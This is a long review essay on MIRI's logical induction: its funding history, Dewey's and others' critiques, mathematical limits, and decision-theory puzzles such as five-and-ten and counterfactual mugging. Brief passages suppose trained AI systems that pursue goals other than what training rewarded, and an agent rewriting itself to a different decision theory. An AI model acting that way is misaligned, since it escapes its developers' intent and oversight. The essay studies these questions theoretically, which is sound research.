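Here p(x) is the probability the model assigns to the data, L is a quantity that a computer can estimate, and D measures how far the network's answer is from the exact Bayesian one. D is never negative and is zero only when the network's answer is exact. For a given model, p(x) is fixed, so training that raises L lowers D by the same amount. Engineers can therefore say precisely what the network is approximating.

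A system that reasons about other programs or its own beliefs had no comparable ideal, and Garrabrant and colleagues offered logical induction as a first step towards one. Soares repeated the argument in 2017, writing that Bayesian justifications help people design machine-learning systems and that he expected a good model of rationality under logical uncertainty to help in similar ways.

Theorists could use the result sooner. Much of game theory and economics assumes logical omniscience, and a logical inductor can replace the omniscient agent in a model. The slides' example of mature technical understanding is an auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them, and people have applied this analysis to network routing.

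The solution also came years earlier than Critch had expected, which persuaded him that turning unsettled philosophical questions into mathematics, and then grinding through the mathematics, is more fruitful than he had thought. He suggested that the same approach might work for decision theory and logical counterfactuals.

### A reviewer's praise and a larger grant

The result also helped MIRI raise money. On 6 September 2016, six days before it released the paper, MIRI (2016) announced a grant of $500,000 from the Open Philanthropy Project, its largest until then. Open Philanthropy had considered a two-year grant of about $1.5 million a year but decided against it after a long review.

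For this review, MIRI submitted five results it considered particularly noteworthy. Eight academics and four of the funder's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) shared the work of assessing them. They found the research nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of a paper on computer-checked proofs. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student might produce a comparable amount of research without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the research had made real progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for.

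The review barely covered logical induction, the fifth result. No outside academic assessed it, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, heard a presentation and wrote reviews. MIRI considered the result more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy remained unsure until it could study a finished paper.

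Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records an October 2017 award of $3.75 million over three years. This was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate and not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons for the change. First, Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Second, it had received "a very positive review" of logical induction from an unnamed machine-learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation, both in the machine-learning community and with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications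 who was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

So the grant rested heavily, but not entirely, on one person's opinion of this paper. Open Philanthropy would not generally have made such a grant to another lab for that reason alone. It also valued MIRI's thoughtfulness and distinctive perspective. Its other advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. The review mainly strengthened the case for a more modest claim, that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". In February 2019 Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended a further $2,652,500 over two years and described the basic arguments for and against much as before.

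### The case that it has little bearing on real systems

In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers judged the importance of the research separately from its quality. They generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing risks from advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning (training large neural networks on data).

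Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours studying the agenda, set out his own argument in 2017. His subject was what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. The theory of logical uncertainty is one part of this. He began with the best case he could make for it:

1. Advanced AI systems will have a huge impact, and people won't be able to intervene in many of them once they are capable enough.
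2. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers should therefore understand deeply what they are doing, starting with such an account.

Soares called this a decent summary but rephrased the third step. He worried about choices that look small early on but make the finished system very hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which is still a major source of security holes. He did not think that every small flaw leads to disaster, and expected that a seriously flawed design would most likely just fail to work.

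Dewey agreed that existing theories such as Solomonoff's were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI system they could not describe well enough to trust. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide such a description. He found no case in which a complete axiomatic account of an AI system had helped anyone design a real one or predict and fix its problems. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI were the closest precedents. Two accomplished researchers told Dewey that AIXI had been a useful inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI had in mind.

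He saw two ways in which relating a practical system to an ideal might fail to make the system more reliable. The ideal might be so demanding that no practical approximation keeps its good properties. Or an approximation might exist but not explain the system. In theory, one might describe a neural network that learns to predict its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's method, but the description may not help anyone see how the network works or when it will fail.

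Dewey also counted other researchers' lack of interest as evidence against highly reliable agent design. He thought that if it were good basic science, a reasonable number of AI researchers would recognise it, even if its style was foreign to them. He considered whether MIRI's distance from universities and unusual way of writing had put them off. He accepted this explanation for MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance even though few philosophers had taken it up. But AI researchers had taken up some of MIRI's other topics, such as how to specify human values and how to keep a system open to correction. This made him more inclined to trust their judgement on highly reliable agent design.

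Finally, he thought it would be better to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach that drew on Christiano's ideas. To reach a very harmful decision, such a system would have to take a series of steps that people endorsed. Its model of people would not have to be perfect because, as Christiano argued, even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed, and a system that is roughly right will ask before it acts. Dewey also expected that if a lack of theory did turn out to be dangerous, some informative failures would appear early, in weaker systems.

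One reader objected that Christiano's approach might look more promising only because fewer people had looked for faults in it. Christiano replied that many of its problems would also come up for MIRI. He pointed out that logical inductors have reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning. He saw this as a reason to work on the shared difficulties before turning to logical uncertainty or self-reference.

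Dewey gave highly reliable agent design about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI in time, if it reached maturity and people did little other alignment research. Allowing for the other research, he lowered this to about 10%. He still favoured funding it, because few others would and because MIRI's researchers, whose judgement he respected, were much more optimistic than he was. He also conceded that a theory of logical uncertainty might prove necessary for reliable systems, though he thought this unlikely.

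### Critics in the age of language models

Dewey wrote before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. Critics can now ask why agent foundations researchers do not test their theories on such systems.

Altair (2025), writing from inside the field, explained in *Agent foundations* that it has no experiments because powerful agents do not exist yet. Altair also thought the field lacked understanding rather than data.

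An anonymous reader replied that if a theory of agency doesn't help us understand humans or current AI models, we have no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems. The reader argued that humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and that anyone can cheaply run experiments on current models. The reader also distrusted the appeal of elegant mathematics, because people remember the abstract ideas that later turned out to describe the world and forget the far greater number that never did.

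Altair had compared agent foundations to the theory of computation, much of which people can work out without experiments. The reader suspected that computation is unusually easy to formalise, and that agency may not be. Even in computer science, proving that an algorithm runs in polynomial time has little practical use if the constants are enormous.

The argument continued in 2026, when *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized some research in the field for relying on metaphor and leaving its assumptions unstated. One reader cited the work on logical induction as a counterexample. Another, quoting from a talk they had given in Tokyo, made a criticism that does apply to logical induction, saying that the field had not caught up with the deep learning revolution. If the field's theories apply to every agent, they said, researchers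 should be able to ask whether ChatGPT uses logical induction in its forward passes, the computations that produce each piece of its output. This critic, who loves abstract mathematics, thought it would be exciting either to succeed in applying the theory to real systems or to discover why it doesn't help with them.

### The case from removing confusion

MIRI's researchers have another defence, which does not depend on anyone applying the theory directly. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares wrote that the purpose of solving problems like these was "deconfusion", which he described as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He said the solutions were not supposed to tell people directly how to build well-aligned AI.

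He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor and others later developed clear concepts that anyone can learn, so by twenty he was no longer confused, even though he was not as good a mathematician as those of 1700. Similarly, in physics, Michael Faraday explored electromagnetism with an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed the same understanding in a few lines of mathematics, which other people could build on.

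Soares thought that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" when they talk about mathematics. He called this an interesting hint, not a full answer. This matters for AI because AI systems may also use probabilities to reason about mathematics. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, admitted in the same update that most of MIRI's efforts would seem inane to her without the idea of deconfusion. She mentioned the excitement over logical induction, which involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no engineering. MIRI's researchers had taken great care to check that it wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

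To explain why confusion is dangerous, Soares compared AI development with evolution, which produced human intelligence without any understanding being involved. Evolution selected for genes that spread, but people pursue goals of their own and now use contraception, for example. AI developers might likewise reach very capable systems by trial and error, then find that they pursue something other than what training rewarded. Soares thought that preventing this would take a precise idea of what it means to aim a system at a goal, but he could not yet explain "optimization" or "aiming" without risking nonsense. "Precisely naming a problem is half the battle," he wrote, and nobody could yet do that for the alignment problem.

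In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant tried to describe some of the confusion that remained. They contrasted two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, which is much bigger than she is. Existing theories of rational action describe Alexei, but Emmy has trouble even learning from evidence in the ordinary way. A reasoner using Bayes' theorem favours the hypotheses that gave an observation a high probability. But Emmy has not worked out all the consequences of her hypotheses, so she may not know what they predicted or how much credit each deserves.

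Emmy can't solve this by starting with some probabilities for mathematical claims and updating on each new proof. No computable probability distribution agrees with every consequence of a theory such as arithmetic, so none of the hypotheses she can use is fully correct. As she conditions on more theorems, her beliefs swing wildly instead of settling. Logical induction avoids the problem by requiring protection only from bets someone can find quickly.

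Demski and Garrabrant nevertheless called logical induction "an early attempt" and kept logical uncertainty on their list of open problems, along with logical counterfactuals and trust in a smarter successor. Someone who values deconfusion would not count this against the result, because describing more exactly what nobody understands can be progress.

MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last essay in the same series, cautions against linking each puzzle directly to a particular AI accident. Its author did not expect real systems to fail because they were "too Bayesian", and certainly did not expect anyone to write them in second-order logic. The concern is that today's basic concepts of agency fail for agents inside the world, so developers who still rely on these concepts when they build powerful systems will be in a bad position to understand those systems.

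In the comments on *Embedded Agents*, the first essay in the series, the head of MIRI's agent foundations team compared this research to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Most other researchers make a plan for aligned AI, look for flaws and try to fix them, while the agent foundations team tries to build up understanding until the problem looks easier.

The comment illustrates this with a puzzle that Garrabrant gave to Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, about getting a fixed number of very simple robots to traverse any maze. Hubinger proposed solutions and searched for counterexamples, while Garrabrant instead tried to prove everything he could about the robots until he had proved that he had a solution. The team's head expected agent foundations to be more useful if advanced AI was a long way off, and to hold up better than other research if the field changed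 greatly.

A reader of Altair's post defended theoretical work in similar terms. The reader argued that Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Turing's machines and information theory all came largely from reasoning about first principles, and that such ideas account for a large share of scientific progress. The reader added that most experiments also lead nowhere, so a high failure rate is no reason to reject a whole approach. The anonymous critic replied that those ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them, and that a theorist who cannot think of a relevant experiment cannot find out that a theory is wrong.

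### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Did logical induction solve the problem? Critch put the word "solved" in quotation marks, and Garrabrant and colleagues offered only "a partial solution". The lesson about method is weaker if the hardest parts of the problem remain.
2. Did the solution lead further? Soares hoped for progress on decision theory and counterfactual reasoning. If logical induction really removed confusion, later researchers should also have found such problems easier.
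3. Does it matter for AI systems built by training? Garrabrant and colleagues expected engineers to benefit from an ideal that they can approximate, while Dewey doubted that the ideal would explain anything about a neural network.
4. Does one success predict others? Critch became more hopeful about problems that had seemed out of reach. But logical uncertainty may simply have been easier to turn into mathematics than the rest of alignment.

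## Whether the original problem was solved

Garrabrant and colleagues called logical induction "a partial solution" in 2016, and again in their shorter paper for TARK, a 2017 conference on rationality and knowledge. How much of the problem it solved depends on what the problem was. The 2015 paper on the Benford test ended with the question of whether a single algorithm could learn frequencies and also converge to coherent probabilities. Logical induction solved that problem. But the 2016 paper opens with the question of how much Zhang's theorem on prime gaps should raise a mathematician's confidence in the twin prime conjecture, and it never gives a number or a rule for finding one. In 2017 the researchers conceded that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs "is not very transparent", and that a more principled account of single updates might still be possible.

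Researchers had also never agreed on what form an answer should take. Garrabrant and colleagues mention logicians who add special operators to distinguish kinds of knowledge, AI researchers who study how a program should choose what to think about next, and mathematicians whose numerical methods return a probability distribution for the value of a particular integral. Logical induction assigns probabilities to every sentence of a formal language, but it cannot choose what to think about and is of no practical use for estimating an integral.

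### What mathematicians wanted from it

A week after the paper came out, Yuan described it on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy, and hoped that more mathematicians would take an interest. The most sustained objection in the comments came from David Corfield, a philosopher who had written a book chapter on Bayesian reasoning in mathematics. He was interested in cases like the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional spaces are really spheres. He quoted the mathematician John Morgan, who recalled that experts had no settled opinion on it until William Thurston proposed a much broader conjecture that included it. Thurston's evidence did not bear directly on the Poincaré conjecture, but afterwards a consensus formed that both were true.

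Corfield also worked through a small numerical example. Suppose you have derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend tells you that when the height is zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. A correct formula would certainly pass this test. If you thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would pass anyway, the total chance of passing was 60%, and your confidence should rise to 50/60, or about 83%.

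This is ordinary Bayesian updating, applied to the discovery of a mathematical fact. The hard part is choosing the 10%, which Corfield made up for the example. He thought that logical induction offered very little help in finding such numbers, because nobody can direct LIA towards a particular conjecture. He considered a mathematician's reasons for believing a conjecture one of the most interesting parts of the subject.

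Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the creators of logical induction, replied that logical inductors do learn analogies in a certain sense. Suppose a program can quickly write two lists of hard claims about different kinds of object, and the nth claims on the two lists are usually both true or both false. The inductor's day-n prices for those two claims will then become nearly equal as n grows, except where it has found a way to predict which pairs don't match.

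Mike Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies come as matched lists. One of Corfield's examples was Leonhard Euler, who treated (sin x)/x as an ordinary polynomial to find the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. A later theorem by Karl Weierstrass justified the step in a framework Euler did not have.

Benson-Tilsen also argued more generally that if mathematicians have a procedure for making such leaps, and a polynomial-time program could carry it out, then some trader uses it. The inductor's probabilities must therefore become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions. This follows from the criterion, but only for a procedure that someone applies repeatedly. The criterion implies nothing about how confident Euler should have been on the day he had the idea.

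Yuan thought that how people actually use analogies was probably a question for cognitive science, while the paper was about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. John Baez suggested looking at economists' work on bounded rationality, which takes into account the resources that reasoning uses, and Soares answered that logical induction was at least a start on a good theory of it. Terence Tao commented on a different proposal, by Boaz Barak, for modelling logical uncertainty with complexity theory, and noted that it did not yet have much of a rigorous framework.

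A decade later, Levine introduces logical induction to mathematicians as "one answer" to the question of how a program should assign probabilities to claims it has not yet proved or disproved. People who know the work seem to accept the mathematics. The positive review that helped MIRI win its larger grant in 2017 is further evidence of this. The objections are about how much the theorems guarantee.

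### Any finite record is allowed

The most serious objection starts from a theorem in the 2016 paper. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. This is because if one trader exploits one market, a second trader can exploit the other. The second trader makes no trades until the last day on which the prices differ has passed, then places the same orders as the first, using a stored table of the first market's prices on the differing days where it needs them. It misses only finitely many trades, which change its net worth by a limited amount.

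Garrabrant and colleagues use the theorem when they prove that conditioning a logical inductor on new axioms gives another logical inductor. The proof divides by the price of those axioms, which might be zero on a few days. The theorem lets them replace the price with 1 on those days.

The theorem doesn't give guidance about a particular conjecture. Any finite list of daily prices could be the beginning of a logical inductor or of a market that a simple trader exploits, so nobody could tell which by watching the prices for any length of time. A logical inductor could price the twin prime conjecture at 90 cents the day before Zhang's proof of bounded gaps between primes and at 5 cents the day after. The criterion therefore doesn't determine how strongly Zhang's proof supports the conjecture.

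One reply is that people would run a particular algorithm, not the criterion, and LIA does not choose its prices arbitrarily. There is also an explicit limit on what each trader can win from it. But LIA's prices depend on the order of its list of traders, and the 2016 paper allows any computable order. If the list began with a million foolish strategies, their bets could influence LIA's prices until those strategies ran out of money.

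A better reply is that much of statistics has the same weakness. A method that ignores its first million observations and then estimates an average correctly still converges to the right answer. Solomonoff's predictor is also an ideal with long-run guarantees, but few people say it fails as a theory of prediction for that reason.

The comparison is only partly apt, because statisticians usually know something about how quickly their estimates improve with more data. The margin of error in a random poll of 1,000 people is about three percentage points, and polling four times as many people halves it. Solomonoff's predictor has a similar guarantee. If a program generates the data, the predictor's total squared error has an upper limit that depends on the length of that program. Its average squared error over the first N predictions is therefore at most that limit divided by N.

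LIA comes surprisingly close to this. The trader behind provability induction gains at least 5 cents on every share of a theorem it buys. If it is twentieth on LIA's list, its $1 copy can win at most about $6.3 million, so that copy can buy at most about 126 million shares in total. This limits the number of purchases but not the number of days on which the market underprices theorems, because the trader must wait for one proof before it buys again, and meanwhile the market can go on underpricing theorems without losing money to it. Solomonoff's predictor sees each bit right after predicting it, whereas a proof may take longer to arrive than any schedule someone could write down in advance would allow.

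### The choice of traders and the choice of inductor

Polynomial time is a crude cutoff for which betting strategies count as efficient. It includes a strategy that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n, which no computer could carry out even on day 10. A strategy that takes 2 to the power n/1000 steps is excluded, although it would need only about a million steps on day 20,000.

Some limit on traders' computing time is unavoidable, however. Garrabrant and colleagues took inspiration from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2013 argument that questions about logical uncertainty must be answered partly in terms of computational complexity. Each paradoxical sentence χₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents, so a trader with enough time can run the market's own program, find the exact price and work out whether to buy or sell. The trader obeys the continuity rule because it calculates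 the price for itself and places a fixed order. It gains at least 50 cents when the proof arrives, and if it waits for each proof before betting again, it never has more than 50 cents at risk. Every computable market therefore loses without limit to some trader that has more time.

The logical induction criterion is best understood as one of a family of criteria, each defined by a different class of traders. A theorist has to choose one, and the problem of logical uncertainty does not determine which.

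Even after that choice, many different markets meet the criterion, and their limiting prices can differ. For a sentence that the axioms leave open, the theorems require only that the limiting price lie strictly between 0 and 1. The symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on can represent bits of data if the axioms never mention them. A very short program prints 0 for ever, so the limiting probability that the first k bits are all 0 stays above some fixed positive number for every k. But there are 2ᵏ strings of k bits, so once k is large enough, some other string must be less probable. Reversing the meaning of each symbol for which that string has a 1 gives a new market. This market is still a logical inductor for the same axioms, because any trader that exploited it could relabel its orders and exploit the original. It gives the string of zeros the other string's lower probability, so the two markets disagree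 in the limit.

Probability theory also leaves the choice of starting probabilities open, and Solomonoff's method depends on the choice of programming language. People who start with different probabilities can often calculate how much data will bring them close together. Two logical inductors will eventually agree about every theorem, but nobody can calculate in general when.

There is also a reason to doubt that the criterion has found exactly the right standard. Imagine that an oracle announced a logical inductor's limiting prices on the first day and repeated them every day. No proof could ever improve these probabilities, but a trader could exploit them:

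1. It spends $1 on "b₁" or "not b₁", whichever is cheaper.
2. It exchanges those shares for shares in a more specific claim that also covers b₂, again choosing the cheaper option. The new shares cost at most half as much, so it gets at least twice as many.
3. It continues in the same way with b₃, b₄ and so on, slowly enough to stay within polynomial time.

The trader never risks more than the first dollar. Since no proof settles any of these claims, there is always a plausible world in which every guess was right, so the trader's possible winnings keep doubling. The criterion counts these winnings as real even though nobody will ever collect them. This example does not give computable reasoners an alternative, because no computer could produce the limiting prices, but it does suggest that failing the criterion is not always a sign of bad reasoning.

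### A complaint that no method can fully answer

In June 2026, Mercier and colleagues returned to two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had set for a logic of induction. The logic's language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic. Its probabilities should be accessible, since Putnam thought of such a logic as the design for a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues treat computability as the ideal form of accessibility.

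Gaifman's condition on universal claims rules this out, because no formula of arithmetic can even define probabilities that satisfy it. In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed requiring a definition only for the probabilities of simple empirical statements. Mercier and colleagues object that this proposal gives up the arithmetic that made the language worth having.

They then weaken the requirements to depend only on what Peano arithmetic can prove. Its theorems must have probability 1, and if it proves that two claims exclude each other, the probability that one of them is true must be the sum of their probabilities. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic meets both conditions in the limit. Mercier and colleagues show that some such probabilities are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to each of them. Their method starts with the theorems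 of Peano arithmetic and goes through all other sentences in a fixed order. It accepts each sentence, or its negation if the sentences already accepted refute it. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0. Since evidence cannot change probabilities that are all 0 or 1, they average several theories built this way from different empirical assumptions.

The main negative result is that no program can compute probabilities that meet the two conditions. If one could, a program could also go through the sentences in order and keep either each sentence or its negation, so that everything kept so far has a joint probability above zero. At least one of the two always works, and with enough calculation the program can find one that does. It would then list a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. Probabilities that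 a program can approach only from below, or only from above, cannot meet the conditions either.

Limit-computable probabilities are therefore the best available, but Mercier and colleagues still find them unsatisfying: "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile." They reject the objection that in the long run we are all dead, since scientists rightly rely on large-sample statistics, but they point out that those methods come with rates of convergence. They remain unsure how to define a computable probability function that "learns *logically*".

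Mercier and colleagues cite Hacking's 1967 paper on the same difficulty but not "Logical Induction". One omission is weak evidence about philosophers in general, but it matters because the 2016 paper had already done much of what they propose as future work. They suggest allowing "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that need not be consistent, and requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A and "if A then B" can conclude B. The plausible worlds of logical induction are very similar. They may contain false arithmetic, but any plausible world that makes A and "if A then B" true also makes B true. If those two sentences are together consistent with the axioms, a logical inductor that conditions on them gives B a probability that tends to 1.

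Logical induction also answers part of their complaint about guesses before the limit. Take the claim that some far digit of π is a 7. A program following their recipe step by step would guess 1 or 0, depending on which claims about that digit came first, and keep that guess until it found a refutation. On a late enough day, a logical inductor would price such a claim near 10 cents, a probability of about 0.1, assuming that the digits are as unpredictable as they seem.

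The complaint about the missing rate of convergence applies in full to logical inductors. Their limiting probabilities are limit-computable, but a program cannot approach them from below, whereas it can approach Solomonoff's that way. But the theorem of Mercier and colleagues also shows that no rival could do better. They count a probability as computable if a program can approximate it to any requested accuracy. If a method converged to probabilities that met their two conditions, and a program could calculate how long to wait for a given accuracy, those probabilities would be computable, which the theorem rules out. A method with such a rate would have to give up coherence in the limit or provide the rate only for some sentences, such as those that a program is known to settle within a given number of steps.

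## Whether it led to progress on how an agent should decide

In MIRI's announcement of the 2016 paper, Soares hoped that logical induction would help with decision theory, counterfactual reasoning, and reflection, meaning a system's reasoning about itself and its successors. The obvious way to apply it to decisions was to have an agent take its probabilities from a logical inductor and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Seven months later, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) explained why this does not give a theory of choice for agents that cannot work out every consequence of what they know.

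### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program with access to its own source code, so its choice is a mathematical fact it can reason about. *Embedded Agency* describes a version in which the agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". If it finds a proof with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

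If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. Then the agent finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5.
2. That makes P true. The agent does get $5, and the claim about the $10 holds because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything.
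3. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves P.

The agent finds the proof and leaves the $10 on the table. More thinking would not help, because the reasoning contains no logical error.

A different agent might look for any proof about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and act on what it finds. This agent takes the $10, since it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if the payoffs are harder to calculate, the proof of their true values gets longer while the misleading proof stays about the same length, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

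Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the problem. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is zero divided by zero. A little uncertainty about the agent's hardware makes this probability defined, but the agent may still reason badly. Suppose an agent always takes the left-hand path and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may expect disaster on the right only because it would be malfunctioning if it went that way, and so keep going left. People take the $10 without trouble, but nobody has managed to write down what they do differently.

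### Why a logical inductor does not help

In Garrabrant's version, the agent chooses every day between $5, which has a utility of 0.5, and $10, which has a utility of 1. Each day it uses a logical inductor to calculate its expected utility given each action. It takes the $5 if that has the higher expected utility, and otherwise takes the $10. Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors, this agent ends up taking the $5 every day.

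The construction relies on conditional bets. To bet on φ given ψ, a trader buys a share of "φ and ψ" and sells just enough shares of ψ to cover the cost. If ψ turns out to be false, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader breaks even.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth, which the logical induction criterion allows. Every day it bets that the agent's utility will be 0.5 if it takes the $5 and 0 if it takes the $10. The other traders are too poor to move the prices much, so the agent compares 0.5 with roughly 0 and takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, and its wrong bets about the $10 are void because the agent did not take the $10. The trader keeps its wealth and does the same the next day.

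A logical inductor learns because mistaken traders lose money, but here their bets are void, so they lose none. A better-informed trader could bet that the $10 is worth 1, but that bet would be void too, so the trader would never earn the money it needs to correct the price.

This is a worst case that the criterion permits, and other logical inductors may lead the agent to take the $10. In reply to a comment on Garrabrant's post, the researcher Sam Eisenstat explained that logical inductors are too hard to analyse precisely, so people often study worst cases like this one. He expected such problems to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question. The commenter had suggested adding traders that keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat pointed out that the misleading trader would still lose nothing, because it loses money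 only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10.

The agent can do this by exploring. If the market's probability for an action falls below some small number ε, the agent takes that action regardless of its expected utility. The misleading trader then loses money on the days when the agent takes the $10, and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but a small fraction of days.

An agent that explores may eventually try something disastrous if it makes many decisions. Garrabrant thought it was a more serious problem that trying an action unpredictably can have different consequences from taking it routinely.

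Suppose the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the market's probability that it will take the $5. If ε is 1%, an agent that nearly always takes the $10 gets about $11 on a typical day, while one that nearly always takes the $5 gets about $104. But the market can't predict on which days the agent will explore, so its probability on any given day is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and taking the $10 yields $5 more. The agent learns this by exploring and settles on the $10, even though it would get more by nearly always taking the $5.

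In a more familiar example from *Embedded Agency*, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it. If the applicant concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile and made a habit of it, the interviewer would see that they were dishonest.

### Decisions that need an earlier point of view

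In some problems, an agent does better by ignoring what it has learned. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes one called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse.

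Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should choose the response it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it should pay. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had already named choosing whole policies, along with logical counterfactuals, as a promising research direction.

An agent with a prior, a probability distribution over every possibility it might meet, can always calculate what it would have wanted at the start. A logical inductor has no such prior. It has a record of its earlier prices, but it does not calculate today's prices by updating yesterday's with Bayes' theorem.

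This matters in counterlogical mugging, where a mathematical fact, a digit of π, takes the place of the coin. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* explores an inductor that would keep a procedure for answering its future self's questions instead of a table of prices. But an earlier self may know too little to judge a policy well, or may never have thought of the relevant possibilities.

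Garrabrant thought the problem was important partly because an agent that foresees such a choice would want to bind itself in advance, or to rewrite itself to follow a different decision theory. He also compared it to poker and to keeping secrets. Someone who refuses to answer a question only when they have something to hide gives the secret away by refusing.

### A prior that selective proofs cannot push around

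One response is to look for a Bayesian prior over mathematical claims, so that an agent would have a starting point to return to. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a reasoner with such a prior can be misled by true statements alone. Suppose the reasoner learns by conditioning on theorems as it sees their proofs. Suppose also that a program can compute its probabilities, and that they obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and never give a theorem probability zero. Someone who chooses which theorems to show the reasoner can then push its probability for any sentence it is still unsure about as high or as low as they like.

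To lower the probability of φ, the troll looks for a theorem θ that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely given φ. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise the reasoner's probabilities given φ would be above 50% for every theorem and below 50% for every refutable sentence, and no program can separate theorems from refutable sentences in this way. Since θ is a theorem, so is "if φ, then θ", and the troll shows the reasoner a proof of it. The proof rules out the cases in which φ is true and θ is false, which made up at least half the probability of φ, but none of the cases in which φ is false. The odds of φ therefore fall by at least half.

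The troll can repeat the trick with another theorem. Starting from even odds, ten such proofs bring the probability of φ below 0.1%. The troll can raise it again by doing the same to "not φ". A real example of the first step is the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Learning that this follows from the axiom of choice may make people doubt the axiom.

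A reasoner that chooses which proofs to look for could mislead itself in the same way, even if nobody is malicious. Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner was ignoring how it got its information. For example, a person shown only red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions if they know that somebody is picking out the red ones.

Eisenstat found a prior that resists this, and Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The prior uses Demski's earlier lottery over random sentences, but checks only for contradictions that follow from words like "and" and "not", which a program can always detect. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the order of the draw as the order in which the reasoner will see proofs. When the fifth proof arrives, the reasoner conditions on "the fifth sentence drawn was this one" instead of only on the sentence being true.

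Let μ(φ) be the chance that a single draw picks φ. While φ is unsettled, the next draw might be φ, so the probability of φ is at least μ(φ). The next draw might also be "not φ", so the probability of φ is at most 1 − μ(not φ). No choice of proofs can move the probability outside these bounds. The probabilities also converge, and their limits depend only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on the order in which it sees them. If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limits are coherent.

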